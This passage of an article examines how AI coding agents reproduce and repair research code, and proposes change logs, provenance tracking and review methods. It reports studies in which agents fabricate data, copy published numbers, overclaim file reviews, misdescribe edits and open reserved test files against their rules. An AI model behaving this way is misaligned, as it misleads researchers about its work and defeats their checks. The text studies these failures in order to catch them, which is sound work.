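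The usual 5% threshold assumes a single test. If there is no real effect and an analyst runs k independent tests, the chance that at least one is significant is:

```
1 - 0.95^k
```

When there is no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 23% for five independent tests and 64% for twenty. Specifications run on the same data give correlated results, so the true chance is usually lower, but it is still well above 5%.

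In a reproduction, the expected result can be a particular number. Alizadeh and colleagues describe a hypothetical package whose code gives an effect of 0.12 (p = 0.08), while the paper reports 0.18 (p = 0.03). To try to make the two results match, an agent could change the covariates (the other variables the regression adjusts for), analyse only part of the sample, redefine a variable or cluster the standard errors differently.

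Some of these changes can't produce the expected result on their own. In a large sample, an effect of 0.12 with p = 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.069. If clustering the standard errors differently brought that below about 0.061, the effect would become significant at the 5% level, but it would still be 0.12. To get 0.18, the agent has to change the covariates, the sample or the variables, which means estimating something else. An honest report would state that the code gives 0.12 and the paper says 0.18.

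Agents sometimes search like this. In the alloy study described earlier, Huang's team recorded an agent that tried several temperature ranges and kept the one that best matched the published accuracy.

Researchers often run several specifications to see how much a result depends on them, and they report all of the results. Trying alternatives becomes a problem when the agent uses the published number to choose among them and reports only the one it chose.

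### Reproduction with and without the paper

Alizadeh's team tested how seeing the published results affects agents. Their benchmark has 221 questions about 54 papers, and they ran Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.3-Codex) three times on each. In the main test, the agents had only the code and data, with titles and authors' names removed. Claude Code answered 93.4% of the questions correctly and Codex 62.1%. Claude Code got every question right for 78.0% of the papers, compared with 35.8% for Codex. Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the questions.

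Ten of the questions could not be answered because the package lacked the necessary data. For example, the package for one study of cheating in online surveys included the German sample but not the American one, so an agent that is asked what share of the Americans had cheated should answer "No Data".

In one further experiment, the team added the published paper to each package. In another, they added the paper and also prompted the agent to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results that "most closely align" with the paper's analyses. The third column below is calculated from the other two.

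| Agent and set-up | All 221 questions | The 211 answerable questions | The 10 questions without data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, code and data only | 93.4% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Claude Code, with the paper | 94.5% | 96.0% | 63.3% |
| Claude Code, with the paper and the prompt | 94.1% | 95.2% | 70.0% |
| Codex, code and data only | 62.1% | 60.3% | 100% |
| Codex, with the paper | 65.4% | 64.2% | 90.0% |
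| Codex, with the paper and the prompt | 74.1% | 74.8% | 60.0% |

Both agents recognised every unanswerable question when they had only code and data. With the paper, Claude Code got 11 of its 30 answers wrong (ten questions in three runs), and Codex got 3 wrong. Overall scores still rose because these ten questions make up less than 5% of the benchmark.

The effect of the prompt is harder to judge because Alizadeh's team use inconsistent baselines. They report that it lowered Claude Code's score on the ten questions from 100% to 70% and Codex's from 90% to 60%. But 100% is Claude Code's score without the paper, while 90% is Codex's score with it. (Codex also scored 100% without the paper.) The agents had the paper in the prompted runs, so both should be compared with the runs that had the paper but no prompt. On that basis, Codex fell from 27 correct answers to 18, but Claude Code rose from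 19 to 21. The prompt probably made Codex worse at admitting that data were missing. Claude Code's score had already fallen when it was given the paper alone.

These results all come from ten questions, and three runs on the same question are not independent. The drops for Claude Code with the paper and for Codex with the prompt are large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages could easily differ with another ten questions.

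### Copied numbers and searches

Alizadeh and colleagues report that agents filled the gaps in these ten tasks by copying numbers from the paper, which they could do without running any regressions.

They also conclude that a prompt can push agents towards specification search, but their accuracy scores can't be evidence for this. The team kept a result only if the paper's code had reproduced it in three manual runs. On the answerable questions, an agent that runs the code faithfully therefore gets the published number and has no reason to search. A package like the hypothetical one, with 0.12 in the code and 0.18 in the paper, could not have entered the benchmark. To observe a search, the team would have needed such packages, or logs showing that an agent ran several specifications and chose among them by their results.

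The same design makes the higher overall scores hard to interpret. With the prompt, Codex left 0.5% of questions unanswered, compared with 12.2% when it was given the paper alone. Alizadeh's team suggest that the pressure made Codex persist through errors. That may be right, but a number copied from the paper would also be scored as correct on any question about a published value.

A better test would use packages whose code is known to produce different results from the paper. If the agent reported the published number, or one that matched neither the paper nor the code's output, researchers could read its log to see whether it had copied the published number, searched for edits that would reproduce it, or made a mistake.

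### A direct test of p-hacking

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents search for significant results. They ran 640 analysis sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, using data from four published papers that had found no significant effect. A significant result from the same data would therefore suggest that the agent had gone looking for one.

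Both agents refused when asked outright to produce significant results and described the request as misconduct. However, according to Alizadeh and colleagues' summary of the study, agents usually behaved consistently under normal prompts but could behave differently when the prompt presented trying other specifications as a valid way to explore the data.

Alizadeh's prompt uses similar language. It is written in the voice of a lead researcher who first expresses a wish to report uncertainty "as accurately and transparently as possible", then asks for the results closest to the paper. A person could write something like it in good faith. Alizadeh's team also distinguish asking an agent to "verify that these results reproduce" from asking it to "report what this code produces". The second wording is safer for a repair because a mismatch answers the request as well as a match does.

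Asher's findings don't apply directly to reproduction. The agents in that study were under pressure to find a significant effect where the published paper had none, whereas an agent repairing a package is more likely to be under pressure to match the published number. An agent that refuses to p-hack may still change a script to match a peer-reviewed paper, because the change can look like a bug fix.

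### What agents do when data are missing

Other evidence also suggests that agents fill gaps more readily than they select favourable results. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, wrote 33 research tasks that could not be completed honestly, so the right response to each was to acknowledge the problem. They ran seven models once on every task (231 runs) and labelled the results by hand.

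They classified 36 runs (15.6%) as misconduct. Adding runs with unsound or incomplete work that was not dishonest brings the share to 34.2%. The rates varied greatly between types of task:

| Temptation | Misconduct | Misconduct or flawed work |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning a model on the test data | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Reporting only the favourable measures | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 1 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
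| Inventing steps missing from a lab procedure | 5 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Making up missing data | 7 of 21 | 17 of 21 |
| Replacing a required tool | 7 of 21 | 20 of 21 |

The models almost never gave in on the tasks in the first three rows, which are closest to specification search. Yang and colleagues think models have learned the well-known rules of data science but not the habit of stopping when evidence is missing. With only three tasks of each type, the pattern could partly reflect how tempting those tasks were.

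One task was to analyse sensor readings from industrial equipment, but the data file contained only column names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It then named four machines that weren't in the data and wrote a maintenance schedule for them.

The instructions explain some of this behaviour. They forbade the agent to stop because of "errors, missing data, or uncertainty", so it had to break a rule to give the right answer. The agent had a command for quitting unsolvable tasks, but the command's description called quitting a project failure. The rates of 15.6% and 34.2% therefore apply to agents under heavy pressure to finish, and an ordinary request might produce fewer failures.

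Yang's team tested this by repeating the three missing-data tasks with and without the pressure, three times for each model.

| Instructions | Runs with made-up data | Runs that didn't disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent must not stop | 36 of 63 | 13 of 63 |
| No such pressure | 35 of 63 | 2 of 63 |

Without the pressure, the agents made up data just as often but nearly always disclosed it. These results are a good reason to leave "never give up" out of the instructions for an agent that repairs packages overnight.

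Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that all seven models generated data, but their run-by-run results show that GPT-5.2 never did. Under pressure, the other six did so in every run of two of the three tasks. None did so in the third, where the file contained a week of real measurements. So whether an agent generates data depends on the model and on how much real data it has.

Disclosure solves only part of the problem. Yang's team found that agents often mentioned a limitation in one section of a report but left the main findings and recommendations unchanged. If an agent repairing the survey script had no `answers.csv` and simulated eight answers, a note disclosing the simulation would be useful, but the printed difference would still provide no information about the people in the survey.

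### Agents that gave up favourable claims

Two long projects give a more favourable picture. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The original authors then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

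The rejections were for poor research, not invented results. Kirgis's team read the agents' raw model calls and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better conclusion. Both agents started with more impressive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. One tested a rival method, and the result overturned its own main finding. Before the experiment, 7 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agent would p-hack or cherry-pick.

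The main agent in each project could delegate work to subagents, and the team found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had specific instructions to double-check its subagents' work, caught all five, so none of them reached the final papers. The team didn't run a comparison without that instruction, so we don't know how many cases the main agent would have caught anyway. The team may also have missed other cases, since reviewing logs can't guarantee finding them all.

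One reviewer judged the analysis more harshly, writing that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", meaning choices made after seeing the data. Some of Kirgis's collaborators also thought that settling early on a negative result was close to gaming the task. An agent can follow the data honestly at each step and still let early results determine what it tests next.

Kirgis's agents also had no published answer to aim for. Their goal was a paper good enough for a leading conference, which many different findings could have achieved. The project therefore provides little evidence about an agent that already has an expected output for its script, such as 0.18. The double-checking still applies, because a second agent can compare a reported number with the output file whether or not the first agent had an expected result.

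### Whether to give the agent the paper

The published paper helps agents repair code because it may describe the sample, define a variable or explain which script produced which table. When Codex had access to the paper, the share of papers with failures fell from 27.0% to 5.6%, although some of that improvement may have come from copying from it.

A match between a repaired script's output and the expected result is much less informative if the agent has seen that result. If an agent reproduces a coefficient to three decimals without having seen it, the repair is very probably right, because few mistakes would produce that number by chance. An agent that has seen the coefficient could also have copied it or tried different edits until the output matched.

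In Alizadeh's figures, Claude Code's accuracy with the paper was about 3 percentage points higher on answerable questions and 37 points lower on unanswerable ones. If every error counts equally, the paper does more harm than good once about 7% of the questions are unanswerable. For Codex, which gained more and lost less, the threshold is about 28%. These rough estimates depend on the same ten questions and probably overstate the paper's benefit, because copying may have inflated the gains and a false confirmation is usually worse than a failed run. The estimates still suggest that a strong agent has less to gain from the paper, since Claude Code could run every package without it.

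One compromise is to give the agent the paper's methods and hide its results. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) did this with 48 social science papers that people had already reproduced. The agents had to fill in the masked numbers by writing the analysis from scratch. For the three best agents, the coefficients had the same sign as the originals more than 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence intervals more than 70% of the time. These rates don't predict how well agents would repair existing code, because writing the analysis from scratch is harder and some of the misses may be due to incomplete descriptions in the papers.

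Masking also requires deciding which numbers count as results. If the survey paper reports seven valid answers, for example, that count helps with the repair, but an agent could treat it as a target and drop people until seven remain. Sample sizes are usually worth keeping because they settle questions the code leaves open. The estimates, standard errors and p-values that the reproduction is meant to test should be hidden.

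Removing the paper is not always enough to hide the expected results. Replication packages often include old logs and finished tables, so Alizadeh's team deleted result files before their tests. The agent may also know the paper from training, or find it online if its web access isn't blocked. Even with names removed, Claude Code guessed the exact title of 10 of the 54 papers. Its scores were about as high on papers published after its training data ended, so memory probably wasn't the main reason for them.

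Knowing a paper's identity may still affect agents' results in other collections. Alizadeh's team ran both agents on 28 social science packages from CORE-Bench, an older reproduction benchmark. Both answered all 54 questions correctly when titles and authors were visible, but accuracy fell to 88.9% for Claude Code and 76.5% for Codex when that information was removed. The team suspects the agents had been using it to retrieve or infer answers. Removing it could also have broken some scripts, since Codex's failure rate rose from zero to 16.7%.

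Most reproductions work best when the agent repairs and runs the code with access to the paper's methods but not its results. The agent saves its output, and a person or a separate agent compares it with the paper. If the numbers disagree, the first agent can then see the full paper and look for a mistake in its repair. Any change it makes then needs a reason that would hold even if the published number were different, such as evidence from the old manual that it misread a function. The report should include both the new result and the one from before the agent saw the full paper.

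## What a change log must record

Researchers can report the results from before and after a change only if someone kept both. A change log records both sets of results, along with which edits an agent made, where, and why. It draws on the diff, a record of each run, and the agent's own account of its work.

### Diffs, run records and agents' accounts

| Record | What makes it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
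|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | A program that compares the original and edited files | Every line that differs | Why the agent changed a line, and whether anyone ran that version |
| Run record | The software that starts each run, which saves the command, software versions, random seeds, hashes of the input files, and output | Which code and data produced an output | Whether the code was right |
| Agent's account | The agent | The agent's stated reasons, including for options it rejected | Whether events happened as described |

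For the faulty repair of the survey script, the diff shows that two new lines replaced `clean_answers()`. The run record shows that this version read the deposited `answers.csv` and printed 0.5. Only the agent can say that it took "no answer" to mean zero, and none of these records shows whether that was right.

A diff also misses changes made outside the scripts. An agent can install an older package, set an option on the command line or delete a saved dataset without editing any code. The run record can cover these changes if software writes it automatically and the agent can't alter it afterwards. If the agent lists the commands from memory instead, the list is only the agent's own account of what it ran.

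### What agents' accounts leave out

Many people read only the agent's account, since it is short and in plain language. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with automatic logs of their actions in 5,115 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message contained four claims. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of its session's actions.

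The low share isn't a fault in itself, because any summary has to leave things out. It is more worrying that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its message tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. Some messages also contained unsupported claims. One agent wrote "All tests pass", but its log showed only searches through the test files. There is no reliable estimate of how common such claims are, because the language model's judgments of them agreed poorly with a human reader's.

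Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve recent models to review sets of files and report how they had done it. In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unread. In 622 of those runs (80.4%), it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The test was lenient, since a single distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as read. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

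Agents seem to describe their code changes more accurately. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) and classified 1.7% of the descriptions as seriously inconsistent with the code. The researchers also sorted 432 partial or serious mismatches by hand. The most common problem, found in 45% of them, was that the description included changes the agent hadn't made. Another 22% understated the scope of the changes. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally match their diffs.

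The rate of 1.7% is probably too low. Gong's team used a formula that compares measures such as the length of the description and the size of the change, and it caught only 55% of the mismatches in their validation sample. It would also probably miss one altered number in a long script. Still, the contrast with Smyth's results makes sense. Both the agent describing a code change and a reviewer can look at the diff, whereas a claim to have read a file can't be checked against the files. This is a good reason to have agents write their accounts from the diff.

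### PaperRepro's Nature case study

Zhang and colleagues give an example of a consequential change missing from a report. They ran PaperRepro, whose agents edit copies and summarise their changes, on a *Nature* paper about how access to electricity affects livelihoods. The task was to reproduce a two-panel figure that combines estimates from three statistical methods, which required running six R scripts, totalling 2,364 lines, in a particular order. PaperRepro finished in about 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for a human expert.

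In an appendix, the team mention that 500 model iterations would have taken too long, so "we reduce the runs to 2". The agent's summary omits this change. It lists six edited scripts but only two kinds of modification: changing data paths from relative to absolute and saving the output to files. The final report repeats these two, gives the paper the top score of 4 and finds "no discrepancies" between the figures.

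Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether they or the agent made the cut. Either way, someone who read only the report would assume the full analysis had run. The cut is a reasonable shortcut for a demonstration, and Zhang and colleagues disclose it in the appendix, but the report should have mentioned it too.

A change log should compare the final scripts with the package as the authors deposited it. A diff against the copy PaperRepro started from would show the cut from 500 iterations to 2 if the agent made it, but not if the team made it before starting PaperRepro, because both versions would then contain the 2. The file names don't show the cut either. One of the edited scripts is still called `Figure03_results_full_country_n500_modified.R`, where "n500" presumably refers to the 500 iterations.

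The team describe the reproduced figure as nearly identical to the published one. The number of iterations may have little effect on its appearance. Or the last script may have used results the authors had already saved, since the package's data folder includes a file called `two_unit_results_df.csv`. In that case, the shortened run might have contributed little to the figure. A record of which files the last script read, and which run wrote them, would show which explanation is right.

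### What each entry needs

PaperRepro's summary describes the edits to all six scripts together, so a reader can't tell which script contains which edit. It also includes only what the agent thought worth mentioning. A program should instead create the entries from the diff, one for each edit in each file. This prevents the agent from leaving out an edit, though it can still explain one badly. Changes outside the scripts, such as installing an older package, need entries from the run record.

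For each edit, the agent adds a reason and predicts the effect on the results before it reruns the script. The program then records the output from before and after the edit. If the agent expected no effect and the number changed, either the prediction or the edit was wrong. In the *Nature* case, an entry showing a change from 500 to 2 "to save time" would have been hard to reconcile with a report of no discrepancies.

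If the original script stops with an error, the entry should record the error message in place of an earlier number. If the agent had to guess, the entry should also give the result of any plausible alternative. An entry for the missing-value edit in the survey script might look like this:

```
File:             compare_modified.R (copy of compare.R)
Original line 3:  d$answer <- clean_answers(d$answer)
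New lines 3-4:    d$answer[d$answer == "no answer"] <- 0
                  d$answer <- as.numeric(d$answer)
Reason:           surveyclean no longer includes clean_answers()
Evidence:         none found for how it treated "no answer"
Expected effect:  unknown; one treated person now counts as 0
Output before:    run 2: could not find function "clean_answers"
Output after:     run 3: 0.5, from 8 answers
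Alternative:      run 4: 2, from 7 answers, if "no answer" is missing
```

The agent writes the reason, evidence and expected effect, and chooses which alternative to run. A program fills in the rest. The survey script doesn't print how many answers it used, so the agent has to add a line that counts them.

The agent made the wrong choice here, but a reader who doesn't know R can still see the mistake, because the entry records that a person who didn't answer is counted as zero. A summary such as "replaced a removed function" would also be true, but nobody could find the mistake from it.

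### Tracing a number to its run

The entry also links each result to a numbered run. This link is the start of the result's provenance, the recorded chain back to the code version, data and run that produced it. If a report gives the difference as 2, a reader should be able to trace that number to the output of run 4, and from there to the exact script, the hash of `answers.csv` and the version of R.

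Without that chain, an agent could correct its code and still report 0.5, the result of the earlier run. A complete list of the agent's actions might not reveal the error, because it would include both runs. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) makes this point about current monitoring tools, whose logs can record every call an agent makes without connecting a claim in the agent's paper to the measurement behind it.

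In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) measured how often this connection breaks. They distinguish fabrication, where an agent reports a number it never produced, from misattribution, where the number is real but belongs to a different experiment, measure or run. They used papers from a benchmark that had nine agents each work on fifteen open research problems and kept all of the agents' files.

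The team took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for the source of each one by hand. They excluded 45 as settings or extraction errors, which left 211:

| Source of the number | Count |
|---|---|
| A matching result for the quantity described | 158 |
| Only a different experiment, measure or run | 47 |
| Nothing in the agent's files | 6 |

Misattribution accounted for 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 81% after adjusting for how the team chose the sample. With the same adjustment, the team's figures imply that roughly 23–31% of all reported results were unsupported. The other six numbers had no source, but they may not be fabrications, because an agent could have calculated them without saving them.

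Some agents reported a standard deviation as a mean. Others reported one run's result as the average of several, or attributed a baseline's number to their new method. The benchmark's own assessments also found descriptions that didn't match the work. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, an error much like reporting a full analysis after 2 of 500 iterations.

Searching the agent's files for a reported number is a poor test of its source. It accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers, since most of them did occur somewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels on each matching result:

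```
score = shared words / (sqrt(words in either) * sqrt(words in the paper's text))
```

One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits` and gave it a score of 0.38, above the threshold of 0.12. It then repeated the search with ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751, to check whether the match was a coincidence. None scored as high, so it certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That number occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a training setting that scored 0.11, below the threshold, so the program rejected the match.

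Of the 85 numbers the program certified, people had judged 78 (92%) to be traceable. However, it certified only about a third of the traceable numbers, and most of the numbers it didn't certify were traceable. A failure to certify is therefore a reason to check a number, not evidence that it is wrong. A language model given the same evidence found nearly all the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7.

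These agents were doing new research, and their files contained far more results than a typical repair would produce. The rates may be quite different for repairs, although repeated repair attempts also leave similar numbers with similar labels. The team recommend having a program insert numbers into the report directly from labelled result files. They didn't test this, but it would at least prevent copying errors, and it would link each number to its source.

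### vaibify

*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) describes vaibify, a free tool that automates some of this record-keeping. Barnes designed it mainly for new analyses written by agents, but much of it would also suit repairs. The agent works in a container, and the researcher divides the project into steps, each with its own scripts, input files and output files. By default, vaibify checks every five seconds whether any of these files have changed, using timestamps and SHA-256 hashes.

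If step 8 uses data from step 2 and an agent edits the script for step 2 after the researcher has approved both, vaibify marks step 8 as out of date and displays a warning. This could catch an outdated intermediate file, such as the survey script's `cleaned.csv`. The tool finds these dependencies by searching the code for commands that read files, so it can miss less obvious ones unless the researcher adds them.

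Barnes also proposes a six-level scale, the PROOF Ladder, for how well researchers have controlled and documented an agent's work:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Self-consistent | The tests pass, and the researcher has approved every step |
| 2. Published | The files are public, with a statement of how the researcher used AI |
| 3. Reproducible | Others have what they need to regenerate the results, ideally byte for byte |
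| 4. Traceable | A public history covers everything from the raw data to the results, including prompts and manual changes |
| 5. Regenerated | The researcher gets acceptably close results with a different agent and new code |
| 6. Attested | Independent researchers publicly confirm that they did the same |

A full change log belongs at level 4, but the current version of vaibify can confirm only levels 1 to 3. It can record prompts and manual changes, but both are optional. File monitoring alone would show that a script had changed, but not why.

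There is little evidence so far that the tool helps. Barnes used agents to build vaibify itself and took one example project to level 3. The project was a two-step calculation of when waste heat from data centres would make the Earth uninhabitable. vaibify has over 16,000 automated tests, but these check whether the software works, not whether its users catch more errors. Barnes calls the ideas "proposals at best or assertions at worst". Most of the early prompts used to build the tool have been lost, so even vaibify has no complete prompt log.

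### A written rule that the code broke

Run records can also show when an agent breaks a rule it was given. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Safeguards Have to Run*, describes an autonomous program that ran experiments for a tool to identify songs by the band Goose during live shows. One of its rules was to keep training and test data separate. The program paired recordings and divided the pairs at random, so the same performance could appear in both sets, paired with different recordings, but its report showed the sets as separate.

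Meiklejohn started again with stricter written rules, which reserved 25 recordings for a final test. The program opened 22 of them while it was still choosing its method. Meiklejohn later abandoned this attempt too and found 1,120 generated files from the two attempts in shared storage. A newer attempt had already used 131 of these files to calculate a cutoff. Removing them hardly changed the cutoff, but the program had not recorded where every file came from.

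This is one person's account of one project, so it can't show how common such failures are. If the run record had listed every file the program opened, a simple comparison with the list of reserved recordings would have exposed the problem at the first violation. But a log can only reveal a violation after it happens. Meiklejohn argues that the program should also have been unable to open the reserved files, and that a run should stop when its code contradicts the written method.

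### Which entries to read first

A complete log of a long repair could have hundreds of entries, and many may go unread. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Dizon and colleagues, 2026), a small study, found that software engineers paid less attention to an agent's work as a task went on. In three studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when reviewing long lists of an agent's actions. Summaries were shorter but could hide errors. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, a display designed to make errors easier to find improved people's confidence more than their accuracy.

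These are good reasons to put the important entries first, with the details one click away. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating on actions that are consequential, hard to reverse or uncertain, and warns that constant requests for approval lead people to approve without thinking. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) includes a test of whether monitoring software can pick out decisions that the user should check, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. For research code, a sensible order would be:

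1. Edits that changed a result when the agent expected no effect, and edits with no stated reason.
2. Edits to the choice of data, the treatment of missing values, the statistical model, random seeds or the number of iterations.
3. Edits that rest on a guess, such as the replacement for `clean_answers()`.
4. Deleted code, especially if later scripts might depend on it.

Corrected paths can usually go last, because a program can compare hashes to confirm that the script still reads the deposited file.

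The order of log entries shouldn't depend only on the agent's opinion of what matters. PaperRepro's summary mentioned paths and file saving, so a ranking based on it would have missed the cut from 500 iterations to 2. A simple program could flag every number that differs between the original and edited code. It would also flag harmless changes, such as the width of a figure, but a reader could dismiss those in seconds. Readers can skip the remaining entries until a result looks wrong and they need to find the edit responsible.

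## Checking modified code before its results are accepted

Even with a complete log, someone has to decide whether to accept the result. That decision is the review, and it should rest on the diff, the log and the output together, because each of them misses faults that another would reveal. Here is what a reviewer would find in each for four faults in the survey script:

| Fault | Diff | Log | Output |
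|---|---|---|---|
| Counting "no answer" as zero | Two changed lines | 8 answers instead of 7 | 0.5, which looks plausible |
| Loading an outdated `cleaned.csv` | Nothing | The old file, if the log lists every file the run read | 0.5, which looks plausible |
| Dropping a person to reach a published 3 | One line with a reasonable comment | The discarded attempts | 3, which matches the paper |
| Reporting the result of an earlier run | Nothing | A number from the wrong run | A different number from the one in the report |

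Language models also review research better when they have the logs and code as well as the final paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested how well models could find four kinds of flaw in the work of automated research systems, including data leakage, where test data get into training, and choosing which result to report after seeing them all. The models detected all four significantly more accurately with the logs and code than with the paper alone.

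### Xu and Yang's workflow

Xu and Yang built a workflow that checks reproductions automatically at scale. A language model chooses the next step, reads error messages and selects from recorded fixes. Fixed program code prepares the scripts, runs them and does all the calculations, so the same version of the workflow should give the same numbers whenever it runs on the same files. The model can propose a fix for a new kind of failure, but a person reviews it before it goes into the next version.

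The workflow also separates running the code from checking its results. One group of programs downloads the package, repairs the scripts, runs them and saves the estimates. Another group then extracts the coefficients from the published tables and compares them with the saved estimates. The programs exchange data only through files, so a reviewer can inspect or rerun any step.

Xu and Yang sampled eight papers per year from each of three leading political science journals, for 2010 to 2025.

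| Stage | Papers remaining |
|---|---|
| Sampled | 384 |
| Had a public replication package | 275 |
| Had accessible data and code that could run | 251 |
| Fully reproducible | 237 |

The workflow fully reproduced 94.4% of the 251 papers with usable materials, or 62% of the whole sample. Of the other 14, two were largely reproducible, nine were partially reproducible (50–80% of coefficients matched) and three fell below 50%. After weighting for the number of papers each journal published each year, Xu and Yang estimate that 67.2% of all empirical papers in these journals are fully reproducible. The estimate is 29.6% for papers published before the journals adopted transparency rules and 79.8% for later ones. Missing packages and restricted data caused most of the failures.

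One example is a study of vote buying in Colombia. The workflow ran 25 Stata scripts and matched 31 of the 35 coefficients in the main tables. The other four depended on survey data that the package didn't include because of access restrictions, and the report identified the missing file as the cause. The whole process took less than four minutes.

### What the matching rule misses

After rounding, the comparison pairs estimates with published coefficients one to one. A full match is good evidence for the coefficients, but the rule misses several kinds of problems.

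The workflow saves standard errors, sample sizes and clustering information but compares only the coefficients. Suppose the original code estimates a coefficient of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.30, clustered by town, so the p-value is about 0.10. If an edit removes the clustering and the standard error falls to 0.20, the p-value drops to about 0.01. The coefficient is still 0.50, so the edited script passes even though the effect is now significant at the 5% level.

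Some matches could also be coincidences. Suppose a package prints 200 unrelated coefficients, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The chance that at least one of them rounds to a particular two-decimal value, such as 0.12, is:

```
1 - (1 - 0.01 / 2)^200 = 0.63
```

With three decimals, the chance falls to about 10%. The one-to-one rule helps because one estimate can't match several published coefficients. A whole table of wrong estimates is very unlikely to match by luck, but one wrong estimate in an otherwise correct table could go unnoticed. The risk is much smaller if the program considers only estimates from the relevant regression.

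The workflow looks for mistakes only after a mismatch, when it can go through up to three rounds of fixes. It stops after a match, so wrong code whose output happens to match is not examined further. Each extra round also gives a wrong script another chance to match.

Xu and Yang did not observe these weaknesses, which are inferred from the design. A direct test would plant wrong edits, including edits to the clustering, in packages that reproduce fully and count how many pass. Also comparing standard errors and sample sizes would remove the most obvious gap, and Xu and Yang describe checking uncertainty estimates as a natural next step.

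Many failures on an earlier set of 92 studies were silent, and only consistency checks between stages revealed them. In one case, a rule for disabling graphics commands also flagged the function `estimate_plot_data` because its name contained "plot". One review of a general rule covers every package that uses it, but a bad rule can repeat the same mistake in all of them.

### Circular verification

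A rough calculation shows how much less a match is worth if the agent edited the script to get it. Suppose 80% of an agent's repairs are right, and a right repair always matches the paper. If the agent has not seen the published number, a wrong repair might match it by luck 2% of the time. The probability that a matching repair is right is then:

```
0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 * 0.02) = 0.995
```

If the agent instead keeps editing until the numbers agree, every wrong repair matches too. The probability that a matching repair is correct is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), which is still 80%, so the comparison has added no information.

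There are four main ways to get more independent evidence:

| Remedy | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent re-estimation | A result from code that the agent didn't edit | Two competent analyses can differ |
| Running the original and the copy on inputs where both work | A direct comparison of what they compute | Someone has to get the original running |
| Hiding the reference output | A target that the agent can't aim for | Repeated feedback can reveal it |
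| A separate scoring agent | A second judgement of the result | It may see only the same matching number |

**Independent re-estimation.** In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents write each analysis from scratch without seeing the results, because agents in early versions "would often copy them directly". The team also scanned each run for forbidden files and web addresses, and checked whether any reported number had been typed into the code instead of calculated.

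If a new analysis of this kind agrees with the repaired script, that is strong evidence for the repair, but disagreement is much weaker evidence against it, because even the strongest models matched only a little over 40% of the coefficients exactly after rounding. The papers were often too vague. One paper didn't explain which code its data used for Democrats, so one agent assumed 100 and another correctly guessed 200. Results also varied between runs of the same agent. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the runs for 20 papers, results differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors in 25–32% of the comparisons between runs.

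Re-estimation also has to start before the steps it is meant to check. For part of their work, Xu and Yang re-estimated models in R using datasets exported from the prepared scripts. This can expose a mistake in the regression, but not one in the earlier data cleaning. If an edited survey script had already turned "no answer" into zero, a new calculation from its exported data would also give 0.5.

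**Running both versions.** Differential testing can expose a bad replacement for `clean_answers()` only if the inputs include awkward cases such as "no answer".

Shah's team recommended hiding the correct output from the agent by keeping it in a separate environment. This works best if the agent's output is compared with it only once, after the agent has finished. An agent that can submit repeatedly and learn each time whether it passed can still search for a version that passes, even without seeing the correct output.

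PaperRepro was more accurate with separate execution and scoring agents than with one agent for both, though the test covered only 30 papers. Separation stops an agent from grading its own work. But a scorer that receives only the output and the paper would still accept the survey script that dropped a person to get 3, so it also needs the diff and the log.

### How well people find errors

Many of these remedies end with a person checking the code, so it matters how well people find errors. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science study, look for coding errors and propose further checks. The organisers already knew of errors in the studies, such as badly merged datasets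 and inconsistent standard errors.

Human-only teams used no AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the article, code or data themselves.

| Average per team | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
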